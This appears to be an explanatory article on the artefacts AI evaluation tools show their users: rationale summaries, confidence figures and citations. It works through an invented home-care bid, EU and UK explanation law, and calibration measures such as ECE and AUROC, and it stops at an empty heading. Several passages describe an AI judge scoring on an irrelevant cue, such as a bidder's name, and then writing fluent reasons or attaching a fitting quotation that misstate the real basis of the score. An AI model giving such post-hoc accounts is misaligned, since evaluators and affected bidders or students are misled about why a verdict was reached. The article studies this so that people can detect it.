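# What an AI evaluation tool should show its user: rationale summaries, confidence indicators and input-output mappings

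## What the three artefacts are and what they are meant to reveal

An AI evaluation tool is software in which an AI model assesses material against criteria and gives its assessment to an evaluator, the person who must make the judgement and is responsible for it. The material can be a bid for a public contract, a student's essay, a grant application or the output of another AI system. The model's assessment, or verdict, is a score, ranking or label for one item. Many of these tools now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

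An artefact is anything the tool shows or stores beside the verdict to explain it. Three kinds are common: a rationale summary (a short text with reasons), a confidence indicator (a figure for the tool's level of certainty), and an input-output mapping (a link from the verdict back to the material). Evaluators use them to help decide whether to accept a verdict.

### Who uses these tools

Public buyers have few staff to read long bids. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* lists tasks that software could take over, such as finding missing documents and summarising technical sections, and warns that the risk grows once a tool starts to compare bidders' strengths. OECD's *AI in public procurement* rates the maturity of AI in this field as fairly low, but at least one public body has tried a tool with all three artefacts. Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor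 Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* (2025) describes a trial in which staff prompted a model to find the vendor's exact words on each mandatory question, grade the answer on a scale from "No Response" to "Excellent", justify the grade, rate its own confidence from 1 to 5 and extract supporting quotations. Human evaluators could change any score.

*The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, presents a similar tool for university essays, a prototype from KU Leuven in Belgium that scores an essay one criterion at a time. The marker sees a written reason for each score, a graph of the tool's certainty and numbered references to course readings. The marker must then accept or edit every score. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a review by Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril for the British research funder UKRI, is more cautious. It supports using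 AI to pre-screen and sort applications, but not for peer review or the final decision.

AI developers use LLM judges to check other models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a tool named Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model sets up a scenario, a second responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Inspect Petri*, the manual from Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains the tool, says the judge scores each kind of behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites specific messages to justify the score. An earlier manual, Safety Research's *Scorer*, lists the judge's output as scores, a summary, a justification and quotations, with no confidence figure. Developers automate this work because there are so many transcripts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a related tool that can analyse thousands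 of transcripts in parallel, far more than its staff could read.

### One bid and its three artefacts

An invented case shows the three artefacts together. A county council wants a company to run home care for elderly residents for three years. One of its criteria is "staff continuity", meaning how far the same managers and carers will stay in their posts. Alder Care submits an eighty-page bid, and the council's tool returns the following.

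- Verdict: staff continuity, 4 out of 5.
- Reason: "The bidder commits its team leader and both deputies for the full three years. Staff turnover last year was 9 per cent. The plan for covering long absences is brief, which costs the bid a mark."
- Confidence: "70% confident".
- Cited passage, page 31: "Our team leader and both deputies will remain on this contract for its full term."

The three sentences of reasons are a rationale summary, a short text giving reasons for the verdict. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the British data protection regulator (ICO), uses a similar term, "rationale explanation", which it describes as the "why" of an AI decision. A rationale summary is usually much shorter than the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats free-text reasons, step-by-step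 reasoning and highlighted input as separate forms of explanation, each with its own weaknesses.

A confidence indicator, such as "70% confident", is a number, range or word for how likely the verdict is to be right. The natural reading is that about seven in ten of the verdicts the tool marks "70%" turn out to be right. This requires a standard for what counts as right, and a bid has no answer key. For Alder Care, we take the right score to be the one that a panel of experienced assessors would agree on after reading all eighty pages.

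It is also easy to ask a model for confidence and get something else. The prompt in the Georgia trial asked how confident the score was "based on the clarity and completeness of the vendor's response". But a beautifully clear bid can still get the wrong score, so a rating of clarity is not yet a rating of the chance of error. (The agency itself describes the figure as "not statistical".)

The cited passage is an input-output mapping, a link from a verdict, or part of it, to the parts of the input said to support or produce it. In the Alder Care case, the link runs from the first sentence of the reason to one sentence on page 31, but the turnover figure has no link. The input includes the bid, the scoring guide, the instructions and anything the software fetched. In the Leuven prototype, the numbered references lead to course readings rather than to the student's essay.

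"Input-output mapping" can also mean a stored record of one use of the tool, called a run record here to keep the two meanings apart. A run record contains the model version, instructions, input, output and evaluator's response. Alder Care's would hold the eighty pages, the exact prompt, the 4 with its artefacts and, if the evaluator lowered the score to 3, a note of that change. Georgia's staff kept part of such a record when they tagged each output with the version of the scoring guide and saved it beside the evaluators' notes. A run record doesn't explain why the score was 4, but it allows someone to run the tool again with one thing changed.

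### The basis of a verdict

The basis of a verdict is the inputs and considerations that would have changed the verdict had they been different. The council can look for it by changing one thing and running the tool again. Suppose it edits page 31 so that the team leader and deputies stay for six months instead of the full term. If the score drops from 4 to 3, the full-term commitment was part of the basis. If the score stays at 4, the commitment was not part of the basis, however prominently it features in the tool's stated reason. Now suppose the council replaces Alder Care's name with that of an unknown firm and the score drops. The name was then part of the basis, although no scoring guide gives marks for it. The name is a cue, meaning information that should not affect the verdict.

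*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosopher of science James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if something were changed. Such claims can be false, and an explanation that no check could refute would explain nothing.

Researchers differ in how they alter the input. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes a source and checks whether the answer or its citations change. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests question-answering systems by replacing a value throughout the source passages, including their titles, with a false one and generating the answer again. If the new answer contains only the false value, the model used the passages. If it contains only the original value, the model relied on what it had memorised in training. If it contains both or neither, the case is undecided. For a bid, editing a paragraph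 is often a cleaner test than deleting it, because the bid may lose marks simply because the paragraph is missing. Either way, the tool has to run again. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) accepts a claim that an edit would change the decision only after running the model on the edited input and seeing the decision change.

The test has three limitations. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single drop from 4 to 3 may be chance, and the council would need to run each version several times. Whole-number scores are also coarse, so an edit can weaken a strong 4 to a weak 4 without changing the score. Finally, if Alder Care makes its commitment on both page 31 and page 58, cutting either page may change nothing, while cutting both lowers the score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies the assumption that fails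 in this last case, which is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Much work on explanation relies on this assumption.

A deeper limit is that the test never looks inside the model. *RFEval* (2026) defends this kind of approach on practical grounds, arguing that researchers need a behavioural proxy because a complete account would involve quantities no person could interpret and there is no agreed definition of a faithful explanation. The drawback is that two models might depend on the same inputs and still work differently inside. That seems acceptable for the council, which needs to know whether the 4 depends on the staffing commitment or on the company's name. How the model produces the score internally matters much less.

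### Convincing, supported, faithful, useful

An artefact is faithful if it correctly reports the basis for the model's output. A claim is supported if the cited passage backs it up, whether or not the model used that passage. An artefact is convincing if people find it persuasive, and useful if it helps the evaluator judge better. Jacovi and Goldberg call convincing explanations "plausible" and warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge mistakes a persuasive explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

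The difference between supported and faithful is easiest to see in citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model that already has the answer can write it down, scan the passages and attach one that fits. The same could happen with Alder Care. The model might give it a 4 because of the company's name and polished prose, then quote a suitable passage from page 31 because its instructions require a quotation. The quotation would be real and would support the sentence beside it, but the score would have been 4 without it.

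In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call sources that support an output "corroborative" and sources that helped to produce it "contributive". In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) count a citation as faithful only if it both supports the statement and influenced it. Separating support from influence is useful when a model misreads its source, a case described in *ContextCite* (2024). The misread passage doesn't support anything the model wrote, but a person needs to see it to find the mistake.

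Any of the four properties can occur alone, as some variations on the Alder Care verdict show. Suppose the right score is 2, but the tool gives a 4 because of the company's name and justifies it with a fluent paragraph about a turnover figure that isn't in the bid. If the evaluator believes this reason and lets the 4 stand, the reason is convincing but has none of the other three properties. Or the reason might be "The bid names a team leader", with a link to the relevant page. That reason is supported, but the team leader's name didn't affect the score, nobody would accept it as grounds for a 4, and the evaluator learns nothing useful from it.

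A link can be faithful without supporting the score, persuading the evaluator or helping her. Suppose a bid promises the team leader for three months, the tool processes this as three years, and the link leads to the thirty-page annex that contains the line. The link correctly identifies where the score came from, but it doesn't justify the score and is too broad to help an evaluator with nineteen other bids to assess. A link to the exact line would have exposed the error in seconds. A reason can also be useful without having any of the other qualities, if it is visibly wrong. A citation to page 94 of an eighty-page bid doesn't support the score, convince the evaluator or show what the score was based on, but it may prompt her to reread the section and change the 4 to a 2.

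Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about usefulness on a larger scale, with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights misrepresent how the model decides. So better decisions by evaluators are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the only realistic standard is to judge faithfulness by degree. For example, a reason that names two real influences on Alder Care's score but omits the company's name is partly faithful. Faithfulness doesn't apply to the "70%", because the figure doesn't describe the basis for the score. It should be judged by whether it tracks error.

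### Relying on the tool too much or too little

A tool is less useful when the evaluator relies on it too much or too little. Overreliance is following the tool where it is wrong and the evaluator alone would have done better. For example, if the right score for Alder Care is 2, an evaluator overrelies on the tool if she would have given 2 but gives 4 after seeing its verdict. Underreliance is failing to use the tool's help where it is right, as when the right score is 4 but she keeps her own score of 2. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. It treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so an evaluator can distrust the tool and still overrely on it, for instance by accepting every score to meet a deadline.

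Not all studies apply the condition about the evaluator alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found three ways of counting overreliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. The traditional count includes every acceptance of wrong advice, even when an evaluator would have given Alder Care the same mistaken 4 without the tool. A newer approach takes into account whether the person's own answer was right before they saw the advice, and a third measures whether the tool's influence helped or harmed. Checking the person's own answer is fairer to the tool, but it requires a record of what the evaluator would have decided unaided. Most of the studies get this record by asking people to answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. A council that displays the 4 from the start has no such record, so it cannot count overreliance this way.

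*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that accepting wrong verdicts and overriding correct ones have to go into the same measurement, since an evaluator who overrides every verdict will catch every mistake but also throw away every correct score. A single artefact can reduce one error while increasing the other. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that when citations seemed to support the tool's answer, physicians accepted good advice more readily and resisted bad advice less.

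### Four views and four questions

There are four main views on what a tool should produce. The first is that it should give written reasons, so that the evaluator can examine and dispute them. The second is that its confidence should decide which verdicts a person checks. The third is that it should show the evidence, such as page 31, but not the score of 4. The fourth is that run records and tests should take priority over any explanation.

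Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Do written reasons describe what influenced the verdict? Are confidence scores higher for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones? Do citations and other links point to the input that the model used? And do evaluators catch more errors when they see any of this information?

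## The case for written reasons

People who want a tool to give written reasons mostly want them so that someone can dispute the verdict. If the tool gives only "4 out of 5", the council's evaluator can argue only about the number. If it adds that "staff turnover last year was 9 per cent" and "the plan for covering long absences is brief", she can check the turnover figure in the bid and may disagree that the plan is brief.

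ICO, the British regulator, describes the purpose in much the same way. It says people who dislike a decision can use the reasons to check for flawed reasoning and challenge the decision, while those who accept the reasoning can use it to do better next time. For Alder Care, that would mean writing a fuller absence plan. ICO also says that staff, the people affected and outside auditors may need different levels of detail, so one paragraph will rarely suit them all.

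BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations from over 30 European countries, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without an explanation, people cannot tell whether a decision about their credit, insurance, job or housing was justified, spot errors or discrimination, or challenge the outcome. It wants companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request. For teachers, the issue is more about professional control. Keulemans and colleagues, who built the Leuven essay-marking prototype, argue that educators need to see the reasons behind a score to evaluate it and, where necessary, override it.

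All of this requires reasons specific enough that a reader could check them against the bid and find them wrong. "A strong response overall" is useless here because it is too vague for anything in the bid to contradict.

### Four ways to produce a rationale summary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already generated. So whether a tool asks for the reason before or after the verdict affects what a user can learn from the reason.

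In the simplest design, the model gives the score first and the reason after. The reason cannot have caused the score, because the model had already given the score when it began the explanation. The reason may still be accurate, since the bid remains in the input and the features that led the model to give it a 4 may also shape the explanation. But the model is now generating text to go with a 4, and that text would be just as fluent if the company's name had led to the score.

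A tool can also ask for the reason before the score. The score then depends partly on the reason, so the reason can reveal considerations that led to the verdict. If the model had not written "the plan for covering long absences is brief", it might have given a 5. However, the whole bid is still in the input when the model generates the score, so the company's name can influence the score without affecting the reason. The name can also influence the reason, for instance by leading the model to describe a familiar firm's thin plan as "concise". The reason then helps cause the score but gives an inaccurate account of its basis.

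Another approach is to write notes on each criterion before giving a total. The Leuven prototype works roughly like this. Its designers wrote a separate prompt for each criterion in the marking scheme, with example answers and relevant course material, and then combined the outputs. They split the task because very long prompts make a model perform worse. Separate prompts also prevent a favourable note on one criterion from influencing the next. If ordinary software then adds up the marks by a fixed rule, the user can fully inspect the step from the notes to the total, whereas a total written by the model need not follow from the notes. Either way, each mark still needs a reason, which is open to the same doubts as before.

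The last approach is to summarise the model's step-by-step working, or reasoning trace. For an eighty-page bid the trace might run to many pages, so a model condenses it into a few sentences for the evaluator. In principle this is the richest of the four sources, because a trace can include doubts, contradictions between pages and discarded scores. But the trace may not reflect the real basis for the score, and the summary can lose what mattered. Suppose Alder Care's trace includes the line "This is a well-known provider, so the thin absence plan is probably fine." A summary that mentions only the managers and the turnover figure could be accurate and still omit the line that would have made the evaluator lower the score. If the council keeps the full trace in its run record, an auditor can at least find that line later.

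The Alder Care verdict shows how much the format matters. The council's tool first gave a score of 4, then a short paragraph on the managers, the turnover figure and the absence plan.

Now suppose the council's scoring guide divides the five marks into three parts, and the tool writes a note on each part before software adds up the total:

> - Managers (2 out of 2): the team leader and both deputies will stay for the full three years.
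> - Carers (2 out of 2): staff turnover last year was 9 per cent.
> - Long absences (0 out of 1): the plan is one paragraph, with no named source of replacement staff.
> - Staff continuity: 4 out of 5

The evaluator then discovers that the 9 per cent covers only Alder Care's office staff, and that the bid has no figure for carers. The score-first text would leave her knowing that one of the reasons is bad but not how much of the 4 depended on it, whereas the notes let her remove two marks, which lowers the total to 2. People who want contestable reasons want objections to have a definite effect on the score, as hers does here. The notes also make scoring somewhat rigid, because a bid with an unusual strength that fits none of the three parts gets no credit for it.

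### Legal duties to explain

Several laws already require organisations to explain decisions made with AI, but they cover fewer evaluations than one might expect.

In Britain, the ICO describes six types of explanation. One is the rationale explanation, and the others cover who is responsible, what data the system used, how the organisation kept the system fair, how safe and accurate it is, and what impact it has on people. The ICO doesn't expect every organisation to give all six to everyone, but it says that transparency duties continue when a person makes the final decision with AI assistance. The organisation should then explain how and why that person reached the judgement.

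This means that forwarding the tool's reasons isn't enough. ICO's *Task 4* warns that most of the models it covers find correlations, and that a correlation doesn't by itself show what determined the outcome. One of its examples is a job candidate who spent several years caring for family. A model rejects the candidate because long unemployment correlates with poor work performance. A human reviewer has to ask whether that correlation makes sense for this person, and no simple technical tool can answer the question. The reviewer's own reasoning then belongs in the explanation. (ICO's pages are guidance on data protection law, which Parliament amended through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. All of that Act's data protection provisions are now in force.)

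The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information showing that she had very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

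An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose the data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to CK on each factor. The expert also wanted a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice instead held that CK could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, the firm must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

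On a natural reading, the words "actually applied" mean that a rationale summary that misdescribes how the tool reached its score does not meet the duty, however clear or persuasive it is. The Court's suggestion about changed data is also close to the idea of a verdict's basis. A tool that only writes a reason after giving its score has not tested any such change.

The GDPR right, however, applies mainly to decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A mark falls outside that category if a marker really judges the essay, but may fall within it if the marker simply approves every score. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, in the SCHUFA case of 2023, that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it. Someone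 could make the same argument about a university that accepts every score its tool proposes, although it is uncertain whether a ruling about credit extends to marking.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a decision is not solely automated. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the organisation that used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be one of the "high-risk" kinds listed in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The required explanation is different from a rationale summary. A university could arguably comply by telling a student that the tool proposed 12 out of 20, that the marker raised it to 13, and which criteria cost the essay marks. BEUC wants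 more, arguing that the Court's demanding reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86.

Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the eight areas that Annex III covers, and public procurement is not among them. Education is one of the eight, and Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that it includes evaluating learning outcomes. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission tries to draw the boundary more exactly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that a language-learning app that leads to no accreditation falls outside the boundary, while a system that decides who gets a job or a school place falls inside. Some systems in the listed areas are exempt under strict conditions.

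| Evaluation | GDPR right to meaningful information | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automated refusal of credit | Yes | In a listed area, but gives way where the GDPR right applies |
| Essay mark that counts towards a degree | Mainly where no person really decides | In a listed area |
| Screening of a job applicant | Mainly where no person really decides | In a listed area |
| A company's bid for a public contract | No, since the right belongs to individuals | Not in a listed area |
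| Transcript of another AI model | No, unless the verdict is about a person | Not in a listed area |

Neither right therefore helps Alder Care, which has to rely on procurement law to obtain reasons. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has given people assessed for consumer credit a further right to an explanation whenever the assessment involves any automated processing of their data.

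The AI Act's amended timetable leaves it unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not on the list of delayed provisions. But Article 86 depends on Annex III systems being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification do not apply until 2 December 2027. A student who asks about a mark in December 2026 may therefore formally have the right but be told that no system yet counts as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 1 August 2027 as the Commission's deadline for its guidelines on classification. The Act's high-risk rules are not retroactive, so critics in Tech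 Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* fear that some existing systems will escape them.

An organisation may have a clear duty but be unable to meet it. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that whoever must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. For example, a university that buys a marking tool may have the paragraph shown on the marker's screen, while the supplier has the prompts and the model version.

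### What teachers say they need

Legal rights mostly concern the person who receives a decision. The evaluator has different needs, and there is little research on them. The most direct evidence comes from Keulemans and colleagues, who showed their prototype to seven teaching assistants in educational sciences and recorded the discussion. The platform was not fully working, but the scores and reasons on the screen came from a real model.

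The assistants' most common worry was the amount of reading. Each reason was short, but an essay has several criteria and a course has many essays. Four of the seven mentioned the workload, and one said the tool would save no time "because, you need to read a lot more". They agreed that they would not adopt a tool that took longer than marking by hand.

They also wanted to remain in charge. Two described grading as a core duty of teachers, and some felt that the tool constrained them even though they could change every score and reason. One objected to the order of events: "It's not the AI first, it's the teacher first." The researchers suggest a future version that shows the teacher's own score beside the tool's, with an option to hide the tool's. Five of the seven also suggested adding feedback for students, who often receive none. That would be another use for written reasons, and the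 group was more open to it than to a tool that helps decide final marks.

In an earlier session, eight specialists in learning technology worried that the model would judge essays by its general knowledge rather than by what the course had taught, so the researchers tied the written reasons to course readings. The researchers had started with written reasons because previous studies found them more promising than highlighting the words that most influenced a score.

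Supporters of written reasons should worry that the assistants were readiest to skip them when checking language, where the tool was less reliable than on content. Three of the assistants liked the tool for checking language and reference style, and one said of these criteria that "You can almost blindly accept it." The prototype's quality report showed that the tool agreed with human markers less often on language than on content, but the preference remained after the researchers pointed this out. The study cannot establish how markers behave under a deadline, because it involved only seven people talking about a prototype, and they were stand-ins for the staff who would mark the essays.

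### Fluent text in place of thought

Critics of written reasons object that a good paragraph can replace the thinking it is supposed to record. An assessor who writes her own reasons for a 4 must find the managers' commitment in the bid, and she may notice while looking that the turnover figure is missing. If the tool writes the paragraph, she can approve it without opening the bid, and the council's file will look the same or somewhat better. Keulemans and colleagues concede part of this. Their tool's explanations, they write, do not directly reveal how the model works, and they warn that explanations can raise trust and lead to overreliance.

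The same thing can happen to people who receive decisions. The blog SmarterArticles draws on several academic papers from 2026 to argue that companies may give explanations that are "technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless".

Supporters reply that a stated reason can at least be checked and contested, and CK's case bears them out. The explanation she received was apparently wrong. But because Dun & Bradstreet had committed itself to "equal weighting" and a good credit standing, the Vienna court could compare those statements with the refusal and see that they did not fit. The Court of Justice then held that the firm had to explain the difference, assuming the Vienna court established it. If the firm had sent only a number, there would have been much less to compare. (It also took a regulator and several courts, over a €10 phone contract.)

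The reply works best for claims about the material. Anyone with the bid can check whether the turnover figure is there without knowing how the model works. But somebody has to check, so the assistant's "teacher first" and the ICO's demand for the reviewer's own reasoning are sensible additions. The reply is much weaker when the reasons omit something. If Alder Care's name raised its score, every sentence in the summary could still be accurate, and a rival bidder who read it would find nothing to dispute.

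## The case for using confidence to decide which verdicts a person checks

The Leuven teaching assistants did not want to read a reason for every score on every essay, and people who favour confidence indicators start from the same complaint. Suppose Alder Care's council receives twenty bids and scores each on fifteen criteria. The tool returns 300 verdicts, and the evaluator has time to check perhaps 60 of them properly. She can choose those 60 using a confidence rating that tends to be lower when the verdict is wrong, whereas 300 well-written paragraphs of reasons won't help her choose.

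Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, argue that without a confidence score, people must either trust every verdict or review them all, which defeats the purpose of automation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, imagine two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time. If only one has low confidence when it is wrong, that model is much more useful, although an accuracy table would rank them equal.

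School tests in Texas show how scarce evaluators' time can be. A redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many questions with written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, because a scoring engine trained on human-marked answers would grade everything first.

### Showing the figure or acting on it

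A tool can show "70% confident" beside Alder Care's score of 4 and leave the evaluator to decide how carefully to read. The software can instead use the figure for routing, accepting some verdicts and sending the other cases to a person, who may never see the figure or even the verdict.

Texas uses confidence to help decide which machine-scored test answers a person also scores. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the scoring engine scored 9.69 million answers in the reading and writing tests. Human scorers then marked about 28 per cent of these without seeing the engine's score, and the human score became final. Two versions of the engine each flagged the tenth of answers on which their confidence was lowest, and together these made up about 16 per cent of all answers. Other answers went to a person because they looked unusual, for instance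 if they contained many words that were not in the engine's training data. The software also picked about one answer in ten at random, which lets the agency measure errors among the confident scores that no person would otherwise check.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) treat routing and display as separate tools for checking facts in AI-written sentences. They found that showing people the AI's label, explanation and confidence together led to overreliance. Supporters of routing see this as a point in its favor, because routing can use the confidence figure without showing it to anyone it might sway.

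### Where the figure comes from

There are four common ways to obtain a confidence figure, and they can give very different numbers for the same verdict.

The method that needs the least computation uses token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When it writes Alder Care's score, it might assign 70 per cent to "4", 20 per cent to "3", 8 per cent to "5" and 2 per cent to "2". The tool can report the largest of these as its confidence. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects the values for every possible rating and adds together those for tokens that mean the same thing, such as "two" and "2".

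This works less well if the tool writes its reasons before the score. Once the model has written that the absence plan "costs the bid a mark", it is almost certain to give a 4. On another run it might have criticised the plan more harshly and given a 3, but the token probability of the 4 doesn't reflect that.

Some recent products avoid this problem by leaving out the reasons. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and generates no text. Several companies now sell similar "decision models", and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares fourteen of them. A tool built on one gives the evaluator a verdict and a probability but no written reasons. When a judge compares two bids, their order can affect the result, so Li and colleagues ask once in each order and average the two probabilities.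 If Alder Care gets 80 per cent when it comes first and 66 per cent when it comes second, its figure is 73 per cent.

The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, as Georgia's prompt did. This works with any chatbot. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and it can change with the phrasing of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this method mixes two questions: whether the model has any internal signal that it may be wrong, and whether its words express that signal accurately.

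Another method is to run the tool several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. If seven runs out of ten give Alder Care a 4, the confidence is 70 per cent. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common rating as the verdict and its share of the remaining runs as the confidence. Repeated runs cost more than a single run, and agreement between them only shows that the model is consistent. If Alder Care's name raises the score every time, all ten runs will agree on the inflated score and the confidence will be 100 per cent.

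Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) vary the runs more usefully in *Trust or Escalate*. Their method, Simulated Annotators, shows the model a few judgements by one human annotator before asking for its own, repeats this with examples from other annotators, and averages the resulting probabilities. A low average is meant to suggest that people would disagree about the item, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know than whether the model is erratic.

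The last method uses activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Radharapu and colleagues recorded a judge's activations at the last token for thousands of verdicts whose correctness they already knew. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the chance that the verdict is right. They chose the weights to minimise the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An estimate of 0.7 gives a squared gap of 0.09 if the verdict is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

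A probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the computing of ten repeated samples. However, it requires access to the model's internals and a large stock of verdicts with known answers, and a council that rents a model over the internet will usually have neither. The Texas system uses a related method that needs less access, in which a second statistical model predicts from the engine's outputs, rather than its activations, whether the score will match the final human score.

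### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination, whichever method produces it. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that prove right. Discrimination is how well the figure ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence (60 to 70 per cent, 70 to 80 per cent and so on), find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

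> ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the council has the right scores for 100 verdicts. The tool gave 90 per cent confidence to 60 of them, of which 48 (80 per cent) were right. It gave 60 per cent confidence to the other 40, of which 24 (60 per cent) were right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

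Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right verdict ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. The council's sample has 72 right and 28 wrong verdicts, which make 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62.

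A tool can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for routing. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 items and always gives 70 per cent confidence. All 100 verdicts fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70 per cent, so the ECE is 0. But every right verdict has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the council checks everything below 70 per cent, it checks nothing, and if it raises the cut-off to 71 per cent, it checks all 100.

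Conversely, a badly overconfident judge can still separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If a judge assigned 99 per cent confidence to its 70 right verdicts and 98 per cent to its 30 wrong ones, its ECE would be about 0.29, but its AUROC would be 1. A council that checked every verdict at 98 per cent or below would catch all the wrong verdicts without checking any right ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful than calibration for systems in real use, because it does not reflect what the numbers mean. Li and colleagues say that routing needs figures that rank likely errors. Which view is right depends on how the council uses the figure. If the evaluator has time for exactly 60 checks, the software only has to find the 60 verdicts with the lowest figures, so ranking is enough. If she reads "70%" on a screen, she will take it as a seven-in-ten chance that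 the verdict is right, so the figure needs to be calibrated.

Calibration also matters if the council sets its cut-off by cost. Suppose a check costs £20 of staff time and a wrong score costs the council £200 on average. If a check always settles the matter correctly, it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10 per cent. This corresponds to confidence below 90 per cent only if scores given 90 per cent confidence are correct 90 per cent of the time.

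ECE also has a weakness, which is that it depends on where the bins fall. Suppose a tool assigns 61 per cent confidence to ten verdicts, of which seven are right, and 69 per cent to another ten, of which six are right. In a single bin from 60 to 70 per cent, average confidence and accuracy are both 65 per cent, so the ECE is 0. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.09. Radharapu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which sorts the verdicts by confidence and tracks the accumulated gap between confidence and accuracy without using bins.

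A council is unlikely to find any of these measures in a model's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine recent model releases, and none gave calibration results, though GPT-4's report did in 2023. The council would have to score a sample of bids itself and compare its scores with the model's.

### Ranges with a guarantee

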